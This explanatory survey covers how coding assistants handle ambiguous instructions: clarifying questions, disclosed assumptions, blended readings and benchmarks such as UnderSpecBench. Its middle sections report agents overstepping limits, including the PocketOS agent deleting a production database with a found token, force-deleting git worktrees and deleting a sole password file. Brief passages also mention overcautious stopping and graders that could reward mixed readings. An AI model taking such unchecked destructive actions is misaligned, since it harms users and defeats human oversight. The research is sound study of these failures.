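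In another problem, "the square of A + B" could mean $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. If A is 3 and B is 4, the result is 49 or 13. Both programs run without an error, so a user who had not worked out the answer by hand could not tell from the output whether the program used the intended meaning.

### Disclosed and silent assumptions

*ClarEval* illustrates an invented constraint with an assistant that writes, "I will assume the data is sorted." The benchmark counts this as a failure because the assistant didn't ask. But the assistant didn't resolve the ambiguity silently, since the user can read the assumption and correct it.

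CodeLlama's reply to the "organize" request gave less information. It described the code as sorting the items in ascending order but didn't indicate that the order was a choice. A user who wanted descending order might notice, but one who hadn't thought about the order would have no reason to consider it.

In a helpful disclosure, the agent states the choice it made and the alternative. For the subscription reminder, it could write: "I left out customers who have already cancelled. Removing the check in `reminders.py` would include them." Reading this takes the user a few seconds and doesn't interrupt the work. Disclosure is less useful after a long run in which many later decisions depended on the assumption, because correcting it may mean redoing much of the code. Disclosure also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

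Disclosure can't make up for a failure to notice the gap, however. An agent that never considered cancelled customers has no assumption to report.

Both *Ambig-SWE*'s detection test and *ClarifyCodeBench* record whether the model asked a question, but not what it told the user about its assumptions. An agent that explained its guess in the final message would get the same result as one that hid it. The reported rates therefore measure how often models fail to ask, and models may guess silently less often than those rates suggest.

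Writing assumptions down may also improve the code. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) compared code that a model wrote directly from a user's initial request with code it wrote after turning the request into a requirements document. The document improved the results on all three benchmarks, even when no user commented on it. Results improved further when the model asked the user questions while preparing the document. A requirements document would also give users one place to check the assumptions, although the experiment measured only code quality.

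### Artificial requests and cooperative users

The short issues in *Ambig-SWE* are unlike most vague requests, because the researchers told GPT-4o to make them too abstract for a coding agent to solve. The paper found that issues reviewers had marked as naturally underspecified contained more code, error messages and links than these did. Some naturally underspecified issues were just as bare, such as a request for a new text display of a mathematical function with no further explanation.

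A gap is easier to notice when most of the issue is missing, so agents may miss more gaps in ordinary requests than in the test. But an ordinary request also gives the agent more to work with, so the answers may help less than the 74% figure suggests. The researchers didn't use the natural issues because no complete versions existed for comparison.

The simulated user was also more helpful than many real users, who may be busy or not know the answer. It replied at once, could identify which files to change and never showed impatience. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified programming tasks, found that extra questions can take up the user's time without improving the result. Irrelevant or unusable material in the agent's context offset any information the questions gained.

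### Asking in everyday use

The best evidence from real work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software vendor Cosmic, summarising Anthropic's chart, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

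Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops. The agent stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to offer a choice between approaches in 35%. Other stops were for test results, missing passwords or approval.

These figures are compatible with *Ambig-SWE*. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions, and the sessions had a person at the keyboard, whereas the agents in the Hidden setting had no one to ask. The figures count only the questions Claude asked, so they can't show how often it filled a gap without asking. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, may have affected the rate.

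### Newer models

Most of the measurements above come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *CONTRA* (October 2026) has more recent results on the *ClarifyCodeBench* tasks. With the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the Claude Code harness asked 6.26% of the necessary questions and the OpenHands harness asked 8.42%. On tasks with complete instructions, where no question was needed, Claude Code still asked in 5% of cases and OpenHands in 32.5%.

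The result is weak evidence about Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. But *CONTRA* also covers agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a safety and capability report, lists sections on the related problems of overconfidence and lazy investigation, but none on clarifying questions. It reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A coding agent with the same tendency could present a guess as fact.

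OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes substantial improvements in the model's understanding of what users intend. One test it cites measured whether a model faced with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model that stays within its authorised scope can still choose the wrong reading of a request.

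Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, still sees the problem in practice. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) lists inferring user intent and respecting unstated constraints among the things models struggle with and people have to step in to handle. This account draws on the company's own experience and doesn't report how often these failures occur. It also introduces a benchmark the company built to measure such gaps.

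Disclosure may be improving. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, that model reports plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, still advises users to specify at the start when they want it to stop and ask. There are also complaints that assistants stop too readily, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, includes advice for turns that end before the work is done and for caution that builds up during a task.

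## When a guess becomes an action on a live system

An assistant that only writes code gives the user something to review. If it misreads "remove old users" and writes code that deletes accounts by creation date instead of last login, a colleague may spot the mistake before anyone runs it. An agent with access to the database can run the deletion itself, so its guess takes effect before anyone has read it. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be reversed. Others affect people who never saw the instruction, such as changing the settings of a website that customers are using.

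Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe this shift from suggesting code to executing it as the main source of the failures they studied. They searched public GitHub reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary, non-malicious work. They rated 326 of them high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price tiers. Nothing appeared wrong until a $2,400 bill arrived six months later for a set-up that should have cost about $30.

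These numbers don't show how often agents cause damage, because people are more likely to report serious failures than minor ones. Many reports also leave out the user's prompt, so Al Hasan and Biswas don't estimate how many failures began with an unclear instruction. In some cases the instruction was clear. One developer told an agent to add new code without modifying any existing code, but it changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting.

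Asking the user to approve each command restores some of the protection of a review, but less than it might seem. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees* is a first-person account of how this can go wrong. The agent was clearing out unused worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. Git, the version-control tool, won't delete a worktree with unsaved changes unless the command includes a "force" option. The agent used that option, and the author, who habitually approved commands without reading them, lost the changes. The author points out that a human developer would have shown the list of worktrees before deleting any.

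### How UnderSpecBench varies the instruction

Incidents like these can't show whether a clearer instruction would have changed the outcome. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that keeps the task the same and changes only the wording of the request.

The benchmark has 69 task families from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. They include deleting a temporary branch (a separate line of changes in a project), undoing a release, silencing an alert and shortening how long a system keeps its logs. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For example, the tasks that destroy data draw on a 2017 incident in which GitLab accidentally deleted its production database, the live one that customers use.

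Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in three respects. The wording in this table is an invented illustration for the task of deleting a branch:

| What varies | Levels | Clearest or safest | Vaguest or riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: what the user wants done | 4 | "Delete the branch" | "Take care of the branch" |
| Target: which object to act on | 4 | "`tmp/login-test`" | "the old one" |
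| Blast radius: how far damage could spread | 2 | "in my test project" | "in the shared production project" |

Combining the levels gives $4\times4\times2=32$ versions per family and $69\times32=2{,}208$ prompts in all. The researchers wrote the fully explicit version of each instruction by hand and produced the other 31 by mechanically substituting phrases. The files, tools and correct action stay the same in all 32, so differences in the agent's behaviour must come from the wording or from chance.

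The agents worked in isolated containers without confirmation prompts. They used real versions of lightweight tools such as git. For systems too large to run in a container, such as those that manage groups of servers, the researchers built imitations that accept the same commands and return the same kinds of output.

### Scoring what changed

An agent that deletes the wrong branch can still report success, so Ji and colleagues ignore its report when they score its actions. A program instead compares the state of the project and its services before and after the run. It looks for three things: whether the agent performed the intended action on the right object ($I$), whether it acted on a wrong object ($W$), and whether it went beyond the scope that the task required ($O$). These combine into two outcomes:

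$$\text{safe success}=I\land\neg W\land\neg O,\qquad \text{overstep}=W\lor O$$

Suppose the user wants the branch `tmp/login-test` deleted. Deleting only that branch is a safe success, while deleting `tmp/login-fix` instead is a wrong target. An agent that deletes every branch whose name begins with `tmp/` has done what the user asked but has also overstepped. An agent that deletes only the right branch can still overstep by using a more destructive command than necessary. A benchmark that checked only whether `tmp/login-test` was gone would count both oversteps as successes.

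### How often agents crossed a boundary

Ji and colleagues tested three models, two of them in two harnesses each. A run counts as "acted" if it ended in a safe success or an overstep.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among acted runs | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
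| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

The agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, though the paper's abstract gives this range simply as a share of runs. Among all runs, between 27.0% and 46.3% crossed a boundary. The lower range better measures how often a request led to an overstep, while the higher one shows how little the agents' actions could be trusted.

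DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps of the five agents. It acted in 83% of runs, and its actions were about as likely to overstep as those of the more cautious agents. Counting only completed tasks would make it look like the best of the five.

### Which kind of vagueness does the damage

The next table compares the extreme levels of each kind of variation, with all five configurations pooled. The last three columns cover only the runs where the agent acted. A run can have both a wrong target and excessive scope.

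| Instruction | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target clearest | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent clearest | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained damage | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Widespread damage | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

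A vague target did the most harm. Safe success fell from 67.9% to 8.6%, partly because of the test's design, in which the vaguest phrases match several objects and only one counts as correct. Even an excellent programmer forced to guess would often pick the wrong one. It is more revealing that the agents still acted in 59.5% of the runs with the vaguest target, when they could have stopped. Multiplying the two columns shows that oversteps rose from about 23% of all runs with the clearest target to about 54% with the vaguest.

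Vague intent did less damage than a vague target, probably because an exact target narrows down what the user could want. If someone asks an agent to "take care of" a branch called `tmp/login-test`, deletion is a reasonable guess. But the agent can't tell which branch to remove if they ask it to delete "the old one" and there are three old branches.

The agents were barely more cautious when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the prompt described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one, while outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. A careful engineer would normally check more before touching production. However, only the description of the setting changed, and an agent that inspected the project found the same files and services either way. This may have weakened the warning, and the comparison covers only two levels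 of risk, so the result doesn't prove that agents ignore danger in general.

The pooled percentages for acting give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which contributed more scored runs than the others. Weighting the five configurations equally gives about 57% instead of roughly 65%. The configurations also responded differently to a vague target. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code acted in 65.3% of runs with the clearest target and 36.4% with the vaguest, while DeepSeek-v4's rate fell only from 82.9% to 81.3%.

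Excessive scope also varied by type of task. It occurred in 14.4% of runs on managing issues and other project work, 37.6% of those on changing a project's dependencies (the outside packages it uses), 59.8% of those on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% of those on infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that deleting an issue affects only that issue, whereas a routing rule or storage limit may apply to many services at once.

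Agents also seem to have acted more often on the riskier tasks. Excessive scope and safe success can't occur in the same run, and together they make up almost 90% of the infrastructure runs, so the agents must have acted in at least that many. The infrastructure result is based on few tasks (the paper lists seven in one place and mentions three in another), and the paper treats the figure as a trend, not a precise estimate.

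### Why a missing target prompts a question

When an agent didn't act, a separate language model read its final message and classified it as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan with no action. A human reviewer agreed with the model's label in 85 of 100 cases and found seven others too unclear to judge.

Questions became steadily more common as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intent had a less regular effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs that ended with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 33.9% and then 63.1%, but fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Greater potential damage raised the share only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

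Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily word a question when an instruction's target is missing. If the user says "delete the old branch", the agent can list the branches, see in the project which ones fit, and ask, "Do you mean `tmp/login-test` or `tmp/login-fix`?" If the user says "things are a bit messy before the release, can you take care of it?", the agent has no such list. It would first have to work out what the user might want, and it may instead ask something generic, put off the task or guess. A warning that the project is in production makes a mistake more harmful, but the agent can't use it to identify which fact is missing.

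This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The vaguer levels of intent also added hints that the agent was working in a production-like setting, so vagueness alone may not explain the rise and fall in questions. The model and harness also made a large difference. For example, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode.

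### How far the results carry over

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be better at recognising that a target is unclear. The researchers also switched confirmations off, as some users do, so the figures don't show how often a supervised agent would cause damage. In a real company, an agent might also find a message or document that identifies the right branch.

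The scoring is also limited because it accepts only one safe action per task. An agent that archives a branch when it was expected to delete it gets no credit, even though the choice may be defensible. Good questions also get no credit, so an agent that asked about every vague target would cause no damage on those tasks but have a safe-success rate of zero.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly check this with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a production system. When the prompt didn't spell out what the agent was allowed to touch, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code deleted all five.

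The researchers ran 76 such scenarios with and without a passage that stated the permitted scope. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 went outside the scope in 12 scenarios (15.8%), up from 3 (3.9%). Two other models showed similar increases. Leaving out a boundary therefore affects more than just the smallest models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers had selected these scenarios by hand, and in a larger set that varied several features at random, the increase for one of the other models, GLM-4.6, shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

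Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, and OpenAI's scope test of GPT-6 Astra wasn't about vague targets.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known deletion by a coding agent happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

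The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it found that some login credentials didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the production database with a single command, which Crane says took nine seconds.

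Railway's backups of the volume also appeared to be gone, so the company restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the data from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway did have other backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the company restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane on Sunday. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest possible access and explains that a deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, while the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests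 from programs.

Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as an example of what underspecified instructions can cause, because the instruction did not enforce the staging-only limit. Their source, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, doesn't mention an unclear instruction. Crane's post doesn't quote the original request, so we can't judge how clear it was. Crane and Railway agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything.

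When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted a rule against guessing, which Crane says is consistent with the project's own instructions. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events. If it is right, the agent silently guessed at a fact about Railway's storage, which it could have looked up, and not at the meaning of the user's words.

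The case is therefore better evidence of the harm from unchecked assumptions than from ambiguous requests. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a closer example of harm from ambiguity, in which an agent deleted branches from a shared git server after misinterpreting an instruction. Telling the PocketOS agent to stay within staging might have made no difference, because it apparently treated the volume as part of staging. A token that could change only web addresses would have blocked the deletion despite that mistake.

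## When one answer mixes two readings of an instruction

An assistant that guesses silently may still apply its guess consistently. If the guess is wrong, the user can often fix the program by changing one rule. An assistant that mixes two readings writes a program whose parts follow incompatible interpretations, so the program is wrong whichever one the user meant.

Blending also differs from openly offering several answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a request for horror films and thrillers with a $20 million budget. The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. A model can write a labelled database query for each reading and let the user pick. If it instead builds a page whose list follows one reading and whose total follows the other, the user might see "38 films" above a list of 21.

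### Two meanings of "latest"

Suppose a shop exports its orders to a file, and some order numbers appear twice because customers changed their orders. The user asks an assistant to "remove duplicate orders, keeping the latest" and to save the removed rows in an archive. "Latest" could mean the row with the most recent date or the row furthest down the file, since many programs add new rows at the end. The assistant writes two functions:

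```python
def kept_orders(orders):
    kept = {}
    for order in orders:
        old = kept.get(order["id"])
        if old is None or order["date"] >= old["date"]:
            kept[order["id"]] = order
    return list(kept.values())

def removed_orders(orders):
    last = {order["id"]: order for order in orders}
    return [order for order in orders
            if order is not last[order["id"]]]
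```

`kept_orders` compares dates. `removed_orders` ignores them and removes every row except the last one for each order number. Each function correctly implements one reading, so a reviewer who looked at either alone would find nothing wrong. Now suppose the file contains these rows:

| Row | Order number | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2026-03-05 | $80 |
| 2 | 17 | 2026-03-02 | $50 |

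`kept_orders` keeps row 1, and `removed_orders` sends row 1 to the archive. Row 1 ends up in both places and row 2 in neither, so the $50 version is lost. Applying either reading throughout would put each row in exactly one place. If the file is in date order, the two functions are consistent, so a test on such a file passes.

### A simple model of mixing

A small calculation shows how easily this could happen. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a model gives the date reading a probability of 0.6 and the position reading 0.4, and the program has three places where the difference matters. If the model chose independently each time, the probability of a mixed program would be

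$$1-0.6^3-0.4^3=1-0.216-0.064=0.72$$

But the choices aren't independent, because the code the model has already written influences each later choice. Once it has written a date comparison, a model that conditions properly on that choice should treat the date reading as nearly certain and use dates in the other two places. Such a model would use dates throughout in 60% of programs and position throughout in 40%, and would almost never mix the two.

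Real models may fall somewhere in between. Suppose each later choice copies the first with probability $k$, and otherwise the model chooses afresh with the original probabilities. With $n$ choices in the program,

$$\Pr(\text{mixed})=1-0.6\,(k+0.6(1-k))^{n-1}-0.4\,(k+0.4(1-k))^{n-1}$$

| Chance of copying the first choice | Mixed, 3 choices | Mixed, 10 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 99% |
| 50% | 42% | 90% |
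| 90% | 9% | 36% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Occasional lapses matter more in long programs. In this illustration, a model that is consistent nine times out of ten still mixes readings in more than a third of programs with ten choices.

Greedy decoding would prevent mixing here, because the date reading is always more probable. In real code, the more probable reading may change from one function to another. Dates seem natural in a function that prints a sales report, and position seems natural in one that reads a file line by line. Greedy decoding would then pick a different reading in each function and produce the same mixed program every time.

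### Whether models settle on one reading

Models can hold several interpretations at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3 70B a prompt with 80 solved addition problems in random order. A quarter had answers in digits, and the rest had answers written out in English, French or Spanish. For the next sum, 91 + 83, the model gave one form of the correct answer a probability of about 52% and each of the other three between 11% and 22%.

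The researchers also looked inside a smaller Llama model. When the prompt mixed examples of different tasks, the model's internal pattern for the task lay between the patterns for the separate tasks. Inserting an average of two such patterns made the model assign probability to both answers, but also made irrelevant answers more likely.

This uncertainty mostly disappears once the model starts writing. Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task, an effect they call "generation collapse". For example, a model that has written the first word of a number in French is unlikely to finish in Spanish. Their finding is good evidence that models normally stick to one task, at least for short answers.

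Models from 2022 were slower to settle on one reading when they had to infer the task from examples. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Each sentence's label depended on only one of these features, and further examples gradually revealed which. An ideal learner would settle on the right feature as soon as the examples ruled out the other. Every model did considerably worse, including one that beat the human participants.

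### What can break consistency

In code, the opening lines often fit both readings. A program that removes duplicate orders might begin with an empty dictionary and a loop over the orders, whether it chooses which duplicate to keep by date or by position. The model may write many lines before it writes one that fits only one of the readings.

Ambiguous names can spread the problem to other files. If the model names a function `keep_latest`, the name is as unclear as the original instruction. A coding agent that later edits another file may see only a call to `keep_latest(orders)` and have to interpret "latest" again. It could check the file that defines the function, but agents don't always do this. *FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark for adding features to existing software, found that Claude Opus 4.5 often guessed how components in other files worked instead of reading them.

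The assumption of independent choices is most realistic when several agents share the work, because each may interpret the instruction separately. In *E2Edev* (2025), human reviewers examined 360 generated projects. Single models generally kept their code consistent, while setups with several agents often did worse. In MetaGPT, one such setup, inconsistent code (a category that included missing files and syntax errors) caused 44% of the failures. In over 43% of those cases, the programmer agent had not followed the file structure set by the architect agent. These failures to follow a shared plan don't show that the agents read an ambiguous word differently.

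A model may also keep poor track of its earlier interpretation. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that mislead the reader at first. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause, as in "the bill was…". In Pythia 70M, a very small model, internal features for both readings were active at the same time.

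The researchers then asked Gemma 2 2B questions about complete sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled." The correct answer is no, because the sentence means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled. The model answered 71–83% of the questions correctly, but it relied on almost none of the features that had shaped its expectations while reading. If larger models treat instructions the same way, a later part of an answer may not follow the reading that guided an earlier part. People make a similar mistake when they read the whole sentence and still answer that the boy fed the chicken, as they often do.

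Training could also encourage a model to mix readings. Suppose a grader gives one point for comparing dates and another for keeping the last row in the file, because the person who wrote the checklist was unsure what "latest" meant. A program that mixes the two readings can earn both points, while a consistent one can earn only one, so training on that score would favour mixing. No experiment appears to have tested this possible cause on code.

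### Contradictory answers about ambiguous text

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign that models handle competing readings badly. They built a set of 1,645 examples, about a third of them ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or that each is married to someone else. The researchers showed GPT-4 an ambiguous sentence with one of its readings and asked whether each of four statements was true: that the sentence may mean this, doesn't necessarily mean it, cannot mean it, and can only mean it.

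For 76% of pairs of readings, GPT-4 accepted that the sentence may mean either one, but also that it can only mean the first and that it can only mean the second, which is a contradiction. It answered all four questions about a reading correctly 2.5% of the time, while random guessing would give 6.25%. In a separate test, an average of 93.7% of human participants recognised every valid reading of a sentence.

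The result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from the 2023 version of GPT-4. It also measures contradictions between separate answers, not within a single answer. A general tendency to say "true" would produce the same pattern, since a model that agreed with every statement would contradict itself on every pair.

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) describe an error closer to blending, though still outside code. They gave models questions about a name shared by several people or places, along with a document about each. One question asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. The documents covered Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B merged the two men into one, replying that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 gave each man's full name and dates.

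Lee and colleagues call the first kind of reply a "merged answer" and consider it the most problematic of their categories. Two people who sorted a sample of replies agreed closely on the categories, so people can label merging reliably. Most of the models merged answers less often when shown two examples of complete answers. The category is somewhat broader than blending, because it also covers replies that list several correct answers without indicating whom each one is about.

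### Early assumptions that stay in the code

A model can also mix two readings when the user clarifies the request after the model has started writing. Suppose the user first asks only for duplicates to be removed, and the assistant writes both order functions to use file position. The user then explains that "latest" refers to the date. If the assistant updates `kept_orders` but not `removed_orders`, the result is the mixed program above.

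*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that early assumptions persist. The researchers split complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with when the models received the whole instruction at once. On Python tasks, GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6% to 72.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.4% to 68.1%.

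Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction did not in itself make the tasks much harder. Over four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received only the list, but 76.6% when the list came at the end of a conversation that had already revealed the pieces one by one. It had all the information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

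The models' premature answers are a likely cause. On the Python and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored an average of 30.9%, compared with 64.4% when the first attempt came in the last fifth. Later attempts also grew longer. Even the correct Python programs from these conversations averaged 850 characters, 27% more than the 668 for correct programs written from a complete instruction. The researchers attribute this to the models building on earlier attempts without dropping the assumptions in them.

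Models also used information from some messages more than others. In a task where the user supplied new documents with each message, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third messages. Models might similarly overlook a programming requirement given in the middle of a conversation, but this task tested only summaries.

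Laban and colleagues did not check whether the failed programs followed an old assumption in one part and a correction in another. Some may have followed the old assumption throughout, which would be a wrong guess rather than a mix of the two. The extra length of the correct programs is only indirect evidence of mixing, since leftover code that passes the tests may be harmless.

Later work disagrees about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, say that even frontier models do worse when information arrives gradually. They trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in long conversations as they would with a complete instruction, and the models then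 reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Training therefore seems to largely fix the problem, at least in small models.

### The nearest evidence from code

No published study appears to have measured how often code assistants mix two readings of an instruction. Error analyses usually sort failures by symptom. *ClarifyCodeBench*, for example, divides failures on unclear tasks into crashes, wrong answers and programs that run too long. A program that mixes two readings could fall into any of these groups.

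There is evidence that both readings are plausible to models. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 short Python tasks to make them ambiguous. One task was to write a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given `[1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]`, the function could return `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, which keeps one copy of each number, or `[1, 3, 5]`, which keeps only the numbers that appear once.

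The researchers generated five programs per task and compared them in pairs. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4's programs gave different test results in 14.1% of pairs when the instruction was clear and 28.3% when it was ambiguous. Each program may have followed a single reading consistently, so this is evidence of a precondition for blending but doesn't show that any program blended two readings. The 28.3% rate also suggests that the 60/40 split in the illustration is more even than usual, since with that split, two programs that each followed one reading would differ 48% of the time.

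Other research shows that models do write code whose parts don't fit together. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 336 attempts at tasks from ten open-source projects, all at temperature zero. They found 67 structural failures, such as code that relied on a setting the project never declared. Type checks, tests and security scanners missed 65 of them. Tasks that affected many parts of a project had about 45 failures per 100 attempts, compared with 13–16 for simpler tasks. The study did not vary how clear the instructions were, so it can't show that competing readings caused any of the failures.

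Mixed library versions are a related problem. A request to write code "with pandas", a Python library for working with tables, doesn't specify a version. Version 2.0 removed `DataFrame.append`, and version 2.1 added `DataFrame.map`. A program that uses both can't run on any standard release, even though each call works in some version.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a Python library. In one case, a coding assistant failed to use the right function for a mathematical calculation despite having internet search. The right choice depended on whether the installed version already had a newer module. Such failures are evidence that models confuse versions, but we can't use them to measure how often models mix two versions in one program, because a program written entirely for the wrong version fails in the same way.

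### Inconsistency, compromise or blending

Code that seems to mix two readings of an instruction may just be inconsistent. In a project described in *RealBench* (2026), the code for registering students accepted data in two formats, while the code for registering teachers accepted only one. The model may have interpreted an unclear requirement in two ways, or it may have left out the second format by mistake, and the finished code looks the same in both cases.

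Researchers could separate these explanations by having a model write the order program many times from the original request, then from versions that say "latest by date" and "latest by position in the file". If the two functions disagree equally often in all three cases, the ambiguity isn't the cause. If the disagreements largely disappear when the wording is clear, it probably is. The clear versions are essential because models write some inconsistent programs even when the instruction is unambiguous.

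A test can help distinguish a blended program from an ordinary bug by running each function on files where the date and position readings give different results. In a blended program, one function matches the date reading and the other matches the position reading on every file. A function with an ordinary bug will often match neither.

A mixture can also be deliberate and follow one coherent rule. *Automated Update of Android Deprecated API Usages with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Android developers usually keep both the old and the new version of a call in the same code, so that an app works on old and new phones. The code checks which version of Android is running and makes the appropriate call.

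The order program has a small compromise of this kind. `kept_orders` uses `>=` instead of `>`, so it compares dates first and uses file position to choose between rows with the same date. If `removed_orders` followed the same rule, every row would be either kept or archived, and the program would be consistent. A deliberate compromise should pass that check, and the assistant that chose it should be able to state the rule before anyone points out a conflict. A blended program fails the check on any file where an order's most recent date isn't in its last row.

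## Why models rarely ask clarifying questions

In the order example, asking "Does 'latest' mean the newest date or the last row in the file?" would have prevented the mixed program. Assistants seldom ask such questions unless prompted to. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of them in training, but have tested few directly. Not asking is also sometimes sensible, because every question takes the user's time.

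### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant's best guess is wrong with probability $p$, redoing the work after a wrong guess costs $R$ minutes, and answering a question costs the user $c$ minutes. Guessing then costs $pR$ minutes on average. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

$$pR>c$$

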